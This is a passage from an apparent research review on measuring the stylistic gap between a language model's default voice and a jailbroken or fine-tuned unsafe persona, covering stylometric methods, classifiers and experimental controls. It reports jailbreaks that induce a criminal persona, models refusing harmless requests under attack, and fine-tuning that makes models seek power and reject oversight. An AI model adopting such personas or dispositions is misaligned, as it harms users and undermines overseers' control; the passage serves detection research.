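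The benchmark also included plain frequencies of function words, which scored 36 out of 100 overall, against about 51 for LUAR. This is not a fair test of Delta, because the frequencies were not standardised. General-purpose embeddings used to search documents by meaning also did poorly at style, so a low similarity between two such embeddings would be weak evidence of a new voice. LUAR is probably still a reasonable choice when the two sets of texts have closely matched subjects. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared six embeddings and found that a version of LUAR was the best at separating same-author from different-author pairs. When the subjects differ, as they generally will between harmless and harmful answers, StyleDistance or Wegmann's embeddings are safer.

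### What a similarity score means

*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) provides reference values for LUAR scores on ordinary prose, using posts by 50 English-language bloggers. When comparing single posts, which averaged about 200 words, LUAR distinguished same-author from different-author pairs with an AUC of 0.76. With five posts on each side, the AUC rose to 0.96, and similarity averaged 0.756 for the same author and 0.626 for different authors.

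These reference points depend on the amount of text. When each sample was a single post, the average LUAR similarity between different authors was only 0.398. Short samples therefore look less alike on LUAR, just as they look further apart on Delta.

The reference points also do not apply directly to language models. Sawant had Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 3 write posts in the styles of the same bloggers. Some prompts gave no information about the blogger, while others included sample posts or a description of the style. With every prompt, the average similarity to the real blogger was between 0.484 and 0.508, lower than between two unrelated people. Texts that Qwen wrote for different bloggers had an average similarity of 0.858 to each other, so they would all seem to be by one author if judged by the human reference points.

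LUAR could nevertheless identify which texts Qwen had written for the same blogger, with an AUC of 0.918; the average similarity of those texts was 0.932. So a model's default voice and its unsafe persona might have a similarity of 0.86, well above the human same-author average, and still be easy to distinguish. As with Delta, the baseline should be two samples of the default voice, not two bloggers. Topic may account for some of the 0.918, however, because the prompts for each blogger summarised that blogger's own posts, and bloggers have favourite subjects.

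In a companion paper, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, Sawant (2026) argues that LUAR doesn't just detect machine-written text, because it also distinguishes one model from another. Texts by Qwen had an average similarity of 0.918 to each other and texts by GLM-4 had 0.839, but the average similarity between Qwen texts and GLM-4 texts was 0.753.

The wording of a prompt can affect the style of the answer. When Sawant's prompts summarised a blogger's post neutrally, a language model acting as judge accepted 22 per cent of Qwen's unpersonalised texts as possibly the blogger's own. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the prompts quoted the post's first sentence instead. A prompt that introduces an unsafe persona in slang might also lead the model to answer in slang, and the measured gap in style would then come partly from the prompt writer's style.

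### Classifiers trained to recognise a model

A more direct approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of each voice. The classifier estimates the probability that a text belongs to each class, and the researcher measures its accuracy on texts left out of its training. Such classifiers are very good at telling models apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the source of new answers 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

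Shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced accuracy, so most of the evidence was in word choice rather than word order. Formatting mattered only a little. With four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3 per cent normally, 93.0 per cent when the prompts asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4 per cent when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. The classifiers were also right at least 88 per cent of the time on types of prompt absent from their training.

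But models from different developers are easy to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, which share much of their training, accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. For pairs of sizes, it ranged from 63 to 86 per cent. Two modes of one model have even more in common than these four. Two other experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest how widely the results might vary.

In one test, the classifier had to tell the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-tuned version. It was right 96.8 per cent of the time, so further training can change a model's writing enough that it looks like a different model's. In the other test, a single model wrote with different sampling settings, which control how the model picks each word from the likely candidates. The classifier was right between 50 and 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A persona that comes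 from fine-tuning resembles the first case, although a few thousand examples are much less training than full instruction tuning. A persona that comes from a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, as different sampling settings do, but a prompt can give the model a different kind of text to write, which those settings cannot. A classifier's accuracy at telling a prompted persona from the default voice could plausibly fall almost anywhere between the two results.

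If a classifier can tell two models' writing apart better than chance, that is weak evidence that one has a new persona. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. After training on a million texts from each model, a classifier identified the right one 46 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Nobody would say that these three models had different personas. So if a classifier can tell a misaligned fine-tuned model from its original, the researcher should check whether it can also tell the original from a model fine-tuned on an equal number of harmless examples.

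Accuracy is also a poor measure of distance once it gets close to 100 per cent. A slightly gruff persona and one that writes in pirate slang might both be recognisable 99 per cent of the time, although the second is much further from the default voice. Classifiers therefore suit the hypothesis about detection better than the one about vulnerability, which requires a measure that keeps growing as the styles diverge.

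A classifier may also learn a trivial difference. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, classifiers reached around 50 per cent accuracy from the first token of an answer (a word or part of one) alone. If half the default texts were refusals, a classifier could do very well just by recognising apologies. It might also fail on any unsafe persona that was not in its training data. The tests with new types of prompt don't rule this out, because the models in those tests kept their usual voices.

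### Asking a frontier model who wrote it

The newest method, which needs no training, is to give a text to a leading language model and ask who or what wrote it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tried this with stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. The models acting as detectors had no list of candidates, no writing samples and no web access. Each gave a name, a confidence level and its reasons, with quotations from the text.

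Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98 per cent of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20 per cent of those from the other eight developers. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result on that second group, at 35 per cent. It named the exact model for only 11 per cent of all the texts, and for one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. As with the Qwen classifiers, telling developers apart was much easier than telling related models apart.

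The three strongest detectors misattributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two recent Chinese models, to Claude. According to public reports, the developers of both have trained models on Claude's outputs (distillation), which could pass on Claude's style. Alternatively, the detectors may default to a well-known name when a model is too new to be in their training data. Desai and colleagues checked this with a separate stylometric analysis and found the same shifts in style, even after removing the dense style that recent models share. The resemblance in these two cases is therefore probably real. When the detectors attributed other open-weight models' texts to Claude, they usually cited few of its distinctive traits, which suggests that they were defaulting to a familiar name.

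This reliance on familiarity makes the method less useful for unsafe personas. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 per cent of the stories by human authors it said it knew well, but of none of the 91 stories by authors it said it did not know. A detector could not have learned a new model's jailbroken voice, because there is no published work in that voice. It might well attribute an unsafe answer to the right developer, but that would show only that some of the default style had survived, not how much had changed.

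The researcher could instead give a model samples of both voices and ask which one a new text matches. *STEB* includes a small test of this kind, in which models look for other texts by the same author. LUAR ranked a correct text first 83 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 59 per cent of the time, using far more compute. That result may already be out of date, because newer models did much better than GPT-5.2 on a related task. When Desai and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a person or an AI had supplied a text's wording and ideas, GPT-5.2 was right 59 per cent of the time and the best current models over 90 per cent.

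Prompted models explain their answers in words, but the explanations do not reliably show what determined the answers. Nearly 10 per cent of Opus 5.5's explanations for texts written entirely by people cited a date in the text as proof that it predated language models. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, the model's verdicts on wording and on ideas each changed in at most four cases, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. If a detector's explanation cited an unusually menacing rhythm in a jailbroken answer, the researcher would still need to measure the rhythm.

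### Separating harmful text by its subject

Topic leakage is most serious when the two classes have different subjects by design. Suppose that a model writes 1,000 answers about gardening and 1,000 about making weapons, all in exactly the same voice. A classifier could still tell them apart from the nouns, with an AUC close to 1. Shuffling the words would not expose the problem, because the nouns would still be there.

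Sun and colleagues largely avoided this by giving every model the same prompts. That works less well for an unsafe persona, because a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request differ in content, and a classifier can use that difference. In their study, accuracy was still above 90 per cent after another language model had paraphrased or translated the answers, so the classifiers could often recognise a model from the content of its answers even when most of the original wording was gone.

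Style embeddings reduce the influence of content but don't remove it, and with hostile personas it is unclear what should count as style. The 40 features behind StyleDistance include offensive language, politeness and positive sentiment. LISA's highest scores for the sentence "No wonder everyone resorts to performing a murder spree eventually" describe its author as scornful, ungenerous, antisocial, uncaring and dramatic. These describe the attitude fairly, but they follow almost entirely from what the sentence says. A persona that expressed the same view in the Assistant's usual careful prose might well receive some of the same scores.

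Embeddings may also give too little weight to hostility as a feature of style. In *MSTYLEDISTANCE*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the style-against-content test on toxic and neutral sentences in several languages. StyleDistance matched sentences by toxicity instead of content only 15 per cent of the time, and a multilingual version trained for the purpose did so 37 per cent of the time. StyleDistance was trained on English, so the first figure is probably too low for English text. Even so, a small embedding distance would not show that an abusive persona sounds like the default voice.

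## Designing a fair comparison between the two voices

A researcher has to vary the persona and the request separately to tell their effects on style apart. The quickest comparison, which measures the distance between a model's everyday answers and its jailbroken ones, changes both at once because the jailbroken answers come from a different persona and deal with different subjects.

### Four sets of answers

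Suppose a researcher pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a closely related subject. The model answers every request twice, once in its default voice and once in the unsafe persona, which gives four sets of answers.

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| **Default voice** | Ordinary answers | Mostly refusals |
| **Unsafe persona** | The persona's answers to ordinary questions | Unsafe answers |

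Comparing the two voices' answers to the same ordinary requests, which the default voice will answer, isolates the effect of the persona. Comparing the persona's answers to ordinary requests with its answers to unsafe ones isolates the effect of the subject. The quick comparison, between the default voice's ordinary answers and the persona's unsafe ones, mixes the two effects. If the distance it measures is hardly greater than the distance between the persona's ordinary and unsafe answers, most of it is probably due to the subject.

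The default voice's answers to harmful requests are hard to collect. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to four small open-weight models. Three refused 92, 92 and 95 per cent of them, so removing the refusals would leave only five to eight answers from each. The fourth refused 38 per cent.

The few answers that remain are also a biased sample, since by default a model probably answers only the mildest requests. They can only be compared with the persona's answers to the same requests. At 200 words each, eight answers come to 1,600 words, which is not much text for Delta. Sampling several answers to each request adds words but no new requests.

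Without these answers, nobody can tell whether the gap between the voices widens when the request is harmful. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives some reason to think it might. It describes a jailbreak that gave a Qwen model a criminal persona. The model answered harmful questions consistently until ordinary how-to questions moved it back towards its default character, after which it refused the next harmful question about half the time. A persona measured only on harmless how-to requests may therefore look closer to the default voice than it is. Putting each request in a new conversation would at least stop earlier answers from weakening the persona.

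One possible substitute is default text that covers the same sensitive subjects in a harmless form. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) rewrote 265 requests that commercial models had refused, so that they asked for an explanation of the topic instead of usable material. The models answered 263 of the new versions every time. This approach keeps the subject but changes the task from instructing to explaining. The other possible substitute is text from a copy of the model that no longer refuses, provided the copy still writes like the original on harmless requests.

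The comparison should include the persona's answers to harmless requests, even though an attack on a harmless request achieves nothing. A detector trained without them may just learn to recognise the attack. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a detector that flagged 78 per cent of harmless requests written in a jailbreak's wording, and none once its training included such cases. The persona may give very few answers to harmless requests, though, because a model under attack may refuse those too. Under one attack, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused between 30 and 99 per cent of the harmless requests, and one of them refused harmful and harmless requests equally often.

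### Removing refusals

Refusals can make the difference between the two voices look smaller or larger than it is. In the earlier invented example, the default voice uses "I" 6 times per 1,000 words and the unsafe persona 22 times, a difference of 2.0 standard deviations. Suppose the default sample consists of 10 real answers of 400 words and 90 refusals of 40 words that each use "I" twice. The default rate rises to about 27 per 1,000, and the difference shrinks to 0.6 standard deviations. The same refusals would widen the gap on other words, such as "sorry".

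One way to find refusals is to search for typical phrases. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used a list that included "I cannot", "I'm unable" and "I apologize", then had people check the results. The check matters for personas because the list also contains "I do not" and "I don't", which a character who talks about himself will use often. Filtering by phrase alone would delete some of his most typical answers and make him seem more like the default voice.

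Jordan had two language models, neither from the same family as the model under test, label each answer as complied, partial, refused or asking for clarification. Where the two agreed, their labels matched Jordan's own blind labels 91 per cent of the time. Partial answers probably deserve a separate analysis, because they often combine useful material with warnings, and the warnings may be in the default voice even when the rest isn't.

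An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic judge they used to identify successful jailbreaks also flagged 61 to 70 per cent of answers to plain, harmless requests. If a researcher used such a judge to collect unsafe text, much of the collection could be ordinary text.

### Subject matter and instructional register

Matching harmless requests to harmful ones by theme removes the largest differences in vocabulary, and comparing only a list of function words removes more. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), a study of literary style, masked different classes of common words and found that masking pronouns had the largest effect on how well Cosine Delta identified authors. This is a further reason to report results with and without pronouns.

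Two requests can share a subject but call for different registers. If the harmful requests ask for instructions and the harmless ones ask for background, the harmful answers will have more commands, more numbered steps and fewer past tenses, whichever persona writes them. A word-based detector can then end up flagging instructions of any kind, which has happened with at least one detector. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, recommends comparing texts that are roughly alike in topic, genre, register, mode and time.

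The survey also describes the linguist Sandra Mollin's search for "Blairisms", phrases peculiar to the former British prime minister Tony Blair, in a corpus of three million words. Mollin had to filter the candidates heavily because most phrases that look personal belong to a register. Some of an unsafe persona's most striking phrases may likewise be common to fictional villains.

The simplest control is to ask for the same kind of text every time, pairing each harmful how-to question with a harmless one. Adjusting statistically for register is riskier because, if Grieve is right that authors differ because each writes in a subtly different register, it would remove part of the style the researcher wants to measure.

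Language models used as judges can also confuse register with identity. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. Several treated formality as evidence of authorship, and three of them did no better than chance as a result. Such a judge might well attribute a casual answer to a different persona just because it was casual.

### Length and formatting

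Short texts inflate Delta, so both voices need samples of equal length. Taking a passage of fixed length from a random point in each answer works better than taking the first 100 words, because openings are unusual. They contain stock phrases such as "Certainly!", and Sun and colleagues' classifiers did much better than chance when given only the first token.

A classifier can often recognise a voice from formatting alone. Sun and colleagues replaced all the text in chatbots' answers with a placeholder, keeping only headings, lists, bold type and other markup, and a classifier still identified which of five chatbots had written an answer 73.1 per cent of the time. A persona that differed from the default voice only in avoiding bullet points could therefore seem very distinct. In another of their experiments, asking the chatbots for plain text barely reduced accuracy, because the words alone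 were enough to tell them apart.

Deleting the markup only partly solves the problem, because list items are often fragments without "the" or "is", and they remain fragments when the bullets are gone. Prompting both voices for continuous prose works better, although the extra instruction might bring the persona closer to the Assistant. The researcher can check this by running the comparison both ways on a small sample.

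### Echoes of the prompt

People in conversation tend to adopt each other's way of speaking, which linguists call convergence. Language models do something similar, which complicates any study that uses a prompt to introduce the persona. If both the prompt and the answer are full of slang, the slang might belong to the persona or might come from the prompt.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, measured the effect in 16 versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. The models replaced one speaker in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, after seeing at least five turns of the original. Blevins and colleagues compared each reply with the turn just before it. For length and for classes of function words, they scored agreement as

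1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the values for the two turns. If pronouns made up 10 per cent of one turn and 6 per cent of the other, the score would be 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. They also measured how many proper nouns the reply repeated and how many of its words were new.

The two baselines were a random turn from the same collection and the human speaker's (or scriptwriter's) actual reply. The 16 models and three collections gave 48 cases for each measure.

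| Measure | Model closer to the previous turn than a random turn was | Model closer than the human reply was |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81.25% of cases | 62.5% |
| Repeated proper nouns | 100% | 35.4% |
| Share of new words | 85.42% | 79.2% |
| Function words | 91.67% | 10.4% to 56.25%, depending on the class |

Models echoed personal pronouns, which already cause the most trouble in comparing personas, more consistently than any other type of function word. Personal pronouns showed a significant effect against the random baseline in 87.5 per cent of cases, while conjunctions showed one least often, in 37.5 per cent.

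Instruction-tuned models generally echoed less than base models, though they repeated more proper nouns. The study may not represent chatbots very well, because it limited replies to 40 tokens and had the models continue other people's conversations. A follow-up, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026), used transcripts of real ChatGPT conversations to measure how much more likely a reply was to contain a feature when the previous message did. In English, the increase for function words averaged 6.8 percentage points in ChatGPT's replies and 3.5 in users' replies. For common nouns, it was 44.2 points for ChatGPT and 14.1 for users. The function-word figures may be too low, since most long replies contain an article and a preposition anyway, leaving little room for an increase. The transcripts came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and newer models may behave differently.

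The much larger figure for nouns is another reason to prefer function words, but function words need a control too. The researcher can give the default voice a harmless prompt of the same length and style as the persona's prompt. Zhang and colleagues used a similar control when they put an attack's surrounding text around otherwise unaltered requests. In two of their four models, that text caused most of the loss in the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The researcher can also write the persona's prompt in several styles. If the answers become formal when the prompt does, the measured style comes partly from the prompt. The prompt's influence is easier to control when the persona is produced by fine-tuning, because both versions of the model can receive exactly the same prompts.

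### A floor and a ceiling

With these controls in place, the researcher can judge how large the remaining distance is. In the invented example, Delta between the two voices was 1.35. To interpret that figure, the researcher needs to compare it with Delta between two samples of the default voice, and with Delta between the default voice and text in a plainly different style.

For the floor, the model answers every harmless request twice in its default voice, and the researcher puts one answer in each half of the sample and measures the distance between the halves. For the ceiling, another model answers the same requests in its own default voice. All the samples should have the same number of words. If *D* is the distance between the two voices, *F* the floor and *C* the ceiling, the position of the unsafe persona between them is

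(*D* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

Suppose the Delta between the persona and the default voice is 1.35. If long samples give a floor of 0.35 and a ceiling of 1.60, the persona's position is 1.00/1.25, or 0.80, so changing the persona makes nearly as much difference as changing the model. If short samples give a floor of 1.25 and a ceiling of 1.75, the position is only 0.10/0.50, or 0.20, and most of the distance is noise.

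*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* used a floor of this kind for human writing. It split each text in two, had a model continue the first half, and compared the continuation with the real second half. It then divided the average difference by the standard error of the differences between the two human halves. In the English texts, the second halves were noticeably less conversational than the first, so researchers should assign whole answers to the two halves at random rather than split texts by position. Dividing by a standard error also makes scores hard to compare between studies, because standard errors shrink as the sample grows. The formula above largely avoids this if all three distances come from samples of the same size.

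The choice of ceiling also affects the result. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers that distinguished any two chatbots from different developers at least 97.2 per cent of the time, but two sizes of Qwen2.5 at most 86 per cent of the time. A persona that a classifier could distinguish from the default voice 80 per cent of the time would be far below a ceiling set by another developer's model, but near one set by another size of the same model. Reporting both ceilings would be more informative.

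A persona can also go beyond the ceiling, so a position above 1 isn't necessarily a mistake. In the benchmark, GPT-3.5-turbo with ChatGPT's long system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) was closer in style to newer GPT-4 models than to itself with a short prompt, although neither prompt asked for anything unsafe. The default voice and the ceiling model therefore need the same system prompt.

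### Ruling out chance

A permutation test shows how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance. If the persona makes no difference, the labels "default" and "unsafe" are interchangeable within each pair of answers to the same request. The researcher swaps them at random within each pair, recalculates Delta, and repeats this thousands of times. If 12 of 9,999 shuffles give a Delta at least as large as the observed one, the *p*-value is (12 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0013.

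The shuffling has to stay within each request, because some requests lead to unusual language in any voice. Zhang and colleagues showed how much this matters when comparing refusal rates rather than styles. Under one attack, their four models' rates differed by 8 percentage points. Simulating four identical models as though each had answered separate questions gave a *p*-value of 0.12, which fell to 0.03 when they accounted for all four having answered the same 100 requests.

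Permutation also helps when a researcher tests words one at a time. With 150 words and a 5 per cent threshold, about seven or eight will seem significant by chance. *From Genes to Tokens* (2026) tested many textual features for links with particular authors and found far more significant features for every author than expected under random labels.

A small *p*-value shows only that the two sets of answers differ in some way. With enough text, even a tiny difference in formatting would produce one, so the test does not replace the controls or the floor and ceiling.

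### Separation and text length

Separation is how reliably default and unsafe texts can be told apart by style, compared with stated baselines. It determines whether anyone could classify a single answer, which a distance between two large samples doesn't show. AUC is a suitable measure of separation. To calculate it, the researcher builds a profile of each voice from the answers to some of the requests, then scores every answer to the remaining requests by how much closer it is to the unsafe profile than to the default one.

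All the answers to a given request must be on the same side of the split between the data used to build the profiles and the data used to test them. Otherwise the profiles will contain words from the test requests, and the score may reflect shared topics. Holding out whole subjects is stricter. The researcher should also calculate an AUC for two sets of default answers, which ought to be close to 0.5. If it is 0.6, something other than the persona distinguishes the sets, such as a difference in when or how they were collected.

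AUC normally rises with text length, so a single figure can be misleading. The next table continues the invented example, assuming that each word adds independent evidence, so that quadrupling the text doubles the difference between the voices relative to the noise.

| Words per text | Default against default | Default against unsafe persona | Default against another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
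| 200 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 800 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 3,200 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Researchers could disagree about whether the persona is almost indistinguishable from the default voice or easy to recognise simply because they tested different lengths of text. Accuracy probably rises more slowly with length in real text than it would if words were independent, since words in the same answer aren't. Sun and colleagues' classifiers gained little from reading more than about 256 tokens. But combining separate answers can still help a lot, as combining blog posts did when Sawant gave LUAR five instead of one.

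### Two examples of calibration

*Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these controls to harmless personas. Language models played eight kinds of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a busy multitasker, in conversations with five automated service agents. Some prompts described the customer's personality, while others specified a style, including how often the customer should hedge, ask questions or write in capitals. Every customer had the same set of problems to solve. The study represented each conversation by its sequences of two to four characters, then compared how similar conversations were within each persona and between personas.

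The difference between these two averages shows how distinct a persona is. When Claude Opus 5 followed the style-based prompts, the anxious inquirer's conversations had an average similarity of 0.595 to each other and 0.381 to the other customers' conversations, a gap of 0.214. For the busy multitasker, the averages were 0.193 and 0.238, a gap of −0.045. Personas defined mainly by what they left out were hard to distinguish in every model. An unsafe persona that differed from the default voice only by omitting warnings might be just as hard to recognise.

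Across all the personas, Opus 5 had an AUC of 0.565 with the personality descriptions and 0.670 with the style-based prompts, the highest of the nine models tested in text. The Gemini and Gemma models had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.49 with both kinds of prompt. An AUC below 0.5 means that conversations by the same persona tended to be less alike than conversations by different personas. This odd result is probably due to topic. Each persona met each of an agent's five problems once, so two conversations by the same persona never shared a problem, while one in five of the pairs with different personas did.

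Konnelly and colleagues' permutation test gave an AUC of about 0.5, as it should, but the test would reveal this bias only if the shuffling stayed within each problem. Leaving out the pairs that shared a problem would remove the bias. The bias affects both kinds of prompt equally, so it doesn't explain the advantage of the style-based ones. Agents that drew longer conversations out of the customers also had higher AUCs (the correlation was 0.79, though with only five agents), but the style-based prompts still had an advantage when every sample was cut to the same length.

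In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured behaviour rather than style, but the calibration would also work for style. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan then measured how often each version declined to seek resources or power for itself, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests.

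Every version answered every question twice to establish the noise floor. On the questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Training models on increasing shares of harmful answers showed how the measurement responded to changes of known size. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-9B's rate of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by 5 percentage points when a quarter of its training answers were harmful, 15 when half were, 30 when three-quarters were and 43 when all were. With reasoning switched on, the same models showed no detectable change until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. A study of style should therefore keep the reasoning setting fixed or test both settings.

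Kaplan compared each version with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice, because fine-tuning has effects of its own. In Qwen, correct advice alone moved an internal measure of power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's behaviour worse. Delta could easily respond to harmless fine-tuning in the same way. Calculating Delta at each share of harmful training, with the correct-advice model as the reference, would show whether the style gap grows as the behaviour worsens. Even a steady rise would be ambiguous, because the harmful training answers may have their own phrasing, which the model would pick up along with the bad advice.

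Kaplan also reports the smallest change the tests would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, this ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many questions. A study that found no stylistic gap between a default voice and an unsafe persona would need to report the smallest gap it could detect, because a test with only a few short answers could miss even a large one.

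## How much of a model's style survives when it plays a character

Studies in which language models play harmless characters, such as a sarcastic adviser or a conservative encyclopedia editor, give an idea of how far a model's style can move when nothing in the request would make it refuse. Few of these studies include all the controls a fair comparison needs, and they use different measures, but they suggest that some parts of a model's style change much more readily than others.

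### Vocabulary and tone

Words that express an attitude are probably the easiest to change. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedia articles from memory under three sets of editorial instructions: neutral and scientific, left-leaning, and conservative. For each model and topic, they picked 30 subjects that all three personas had covered and compared the articles in pairs. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning persona used words from a list that included "exploitation" and "plunder" up to 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative one. On quantum physics, only one vocabulary difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A persona's views may hardly affect its vocabulary on topics unrelated to those views, so an unsafe persona could look much like the default voice on gardening questions.

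Tone also changes, though it is harder to say how much. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Writing Styles of Persona-Assigned LLMs*, Malik, Jiang and Chai (2024) gave GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3 (all old models now) 35 social identities, such as a chef, a Londoner and a socialist, and had them reply to Reddit posts. They scored the replies with LISA, the embedding that describes traits in words, and grouped its 768 traits into eight broad styles, including "cheerful", "judgmental" and "professional". They then dropped the most common style, "simple", and gave each persona a share for each of the other seven, with the shares adding up to 1.

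They compared these shares using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a style has share *pᵢ* in one set of comments and *qᵢ* in the other, the divergence is

*D* = Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

The divergence is 0 when the two sets have identical shares, and it has no upper limit. Llama's comments diverged from its comments without a persona by only 0.10 when it wrote as a liberal, and by 3.35 when it wrote as a socialist.

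The second persona was not necessarily 33 times as far from the default voice, because the formula is very sensitive to shares of zero. Malik and colleagues added a tiny number to every share to keep the formula defined, and the size of that number strongly affects the result. For example, the divergence between real conservatives' Reddit comments and Mixtral's imitations was 6.31. About 5.2 of this came from a single style, "direct", which had a share of 0.24 on Reddit and zero in Mixtral's comments. The published figures imply that the added number was about one ten-billionth. If it had been 0.001, the divergence would have been about 1.6. Llama's socialist comments also had a share of zero for "direct", which may explain much of their divergence of 3.35.

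The share of "professional" was between 0.05 and 0.11 in the Reddit comments from the seven political groups, and between 0.13 and 0.61 in the models' imitations of those groups. LISA's scores are unreliable for single texts, but the share was too high in all 21 combinations of model and political persona. A model that sounds too formal as a socialist, a conservative and an anarchist has probably kept some of its default voice.

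### The commonest words

A model's use of function words seems to change less between personas than its phrasing does. Saeed and Razniewski counted how often each of 100 function words appeared in each article, then calculated the cosine similarity of the counts for pairs of articles on the same subject by different personas. The averages ranged from 0.96 to 0.98 for GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3. The articles shared few three-word phrases, with an overlap of 0.04 to 0.17, where 1 means identical sets. They conclude that "the underlying model identity is stable across personas".

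A cosine of 0.97 doesn't establish that a model keeps its style when it plays a character, because most pairs of English texts have a high cosine. The cosine between GPT-5-mini's articles and Llama's was not calculated. If it were also 0.97 for articles on the same subjects, the measure could not distinguish one model from another.

Tirvengadum's *Linguistic Fingerprints and Literary Fraud* correlated the frequencies of common words in French novels and found high correlations between all the books, whoever wrote them. Books by the same author had the highest, such as 0.956 for two novels by André Gide and 0.954 for two by Romain Gary. Correlation is usually stricter than cosine similarity because it first subtracts each text's average rate. In the four-word example used earlier to illustrate Delta, the cosine was 0.95 but the correlation was only 0.87. So a cosine of 0.97 between two personas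 does not clearly show that they are more alike than two novels are.

Text length provides a better argument for stability. Most of the articles were around 900 words long, so even two articles in the same voice would differ somewhat by chance. If words occurred at typical English rates and their counts followed a Poisson distribution, the cosine between two such articles would be roughly 0.95 to 0.97. The personas' articles were therefore about as similar as articles of this length could be, which suggests that the rates of "the", "of" and "and", which dominate the measure, hardly changed.

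But the personas had little reason to use these words differently. All three were writing encyclopedia articles, and the prompt asked each for professional, neutral paragraphs. Two human editors with opposite politics might also use "the" at nearly the same rate under those conditions.

The small overlap in phrases is weak evidence that the style changed, since two independent drafts by one writer also share few three-word phrases. GPT-5-mini's articles had almost entirely different section headings under different personas, so they often covered different things. Llama mostly reused its headings, and its overlap in phrases was higher. Saeed and Razniewski have released all the articles, so another researcher could standardise the word counts and use the distance between two models as an upper benchmark. A lower benchmark would require a second draft from each persona.

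### Recognising a model in a role

Another approach is to give several models the same role and see whether a classifier can still tell them apart. Dietrich (2026) did this with political analysis in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*. Claude, GPT, Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and Llama models each assessed 55 political statements five times under the same instructions. Dietrich hid the models' identities in the prompts and trained T5, a small language model, to recognise the source of each text, with Qwen and Llama grouped into one "unknown" class.

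The T5 classifier had an average F1 score of 0.978 on 24 new statements. F1 combines the share of each model's texts that the classifier correctly identifies with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect score is 1. In cross-validation, T5 did about as well with only 440 training texts.

The models' overall vocabulary barely distinguished them. On a standard measure of shared words, one model's analyses of two different statements had an average similarity of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for analyses by different models. T5 probably relied on more specific habits. GPT-5.2, for example, kept repeating the phrase "not verifiable as stated", and Claude laid out its analyses consistently.

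Models evidently remain distinguishable when they play the same role. But because every model was given the same role, the experiment cannot show how much each model's style changed when it took the role on. A more direct test would be to train the classifier on a model's everyday answers and check whether it still recognises the model in character.

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* comes closer to such a test, because each of six models had to write as 100 different people. The models received three product reviews by an Amazon customer and had to write another in the same style about a different kind of product. The study measured success by LUAR distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two LUAR embeddings. Real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, reviews by different people were 0.37 apart, and a threshold of 0.265 best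 separated the two groups.

Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the style of the people it was imitating, with an average distance of 0.30. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.38, and the other four models averaged between about 0.45 and 0.49, which is further than a different customer's reviews would typically be. Gemini's reviews were close enough to count as the same author's 32.5 per cent of the time. The rate was at most 2.5 per cent for every other model and zero for three of them.

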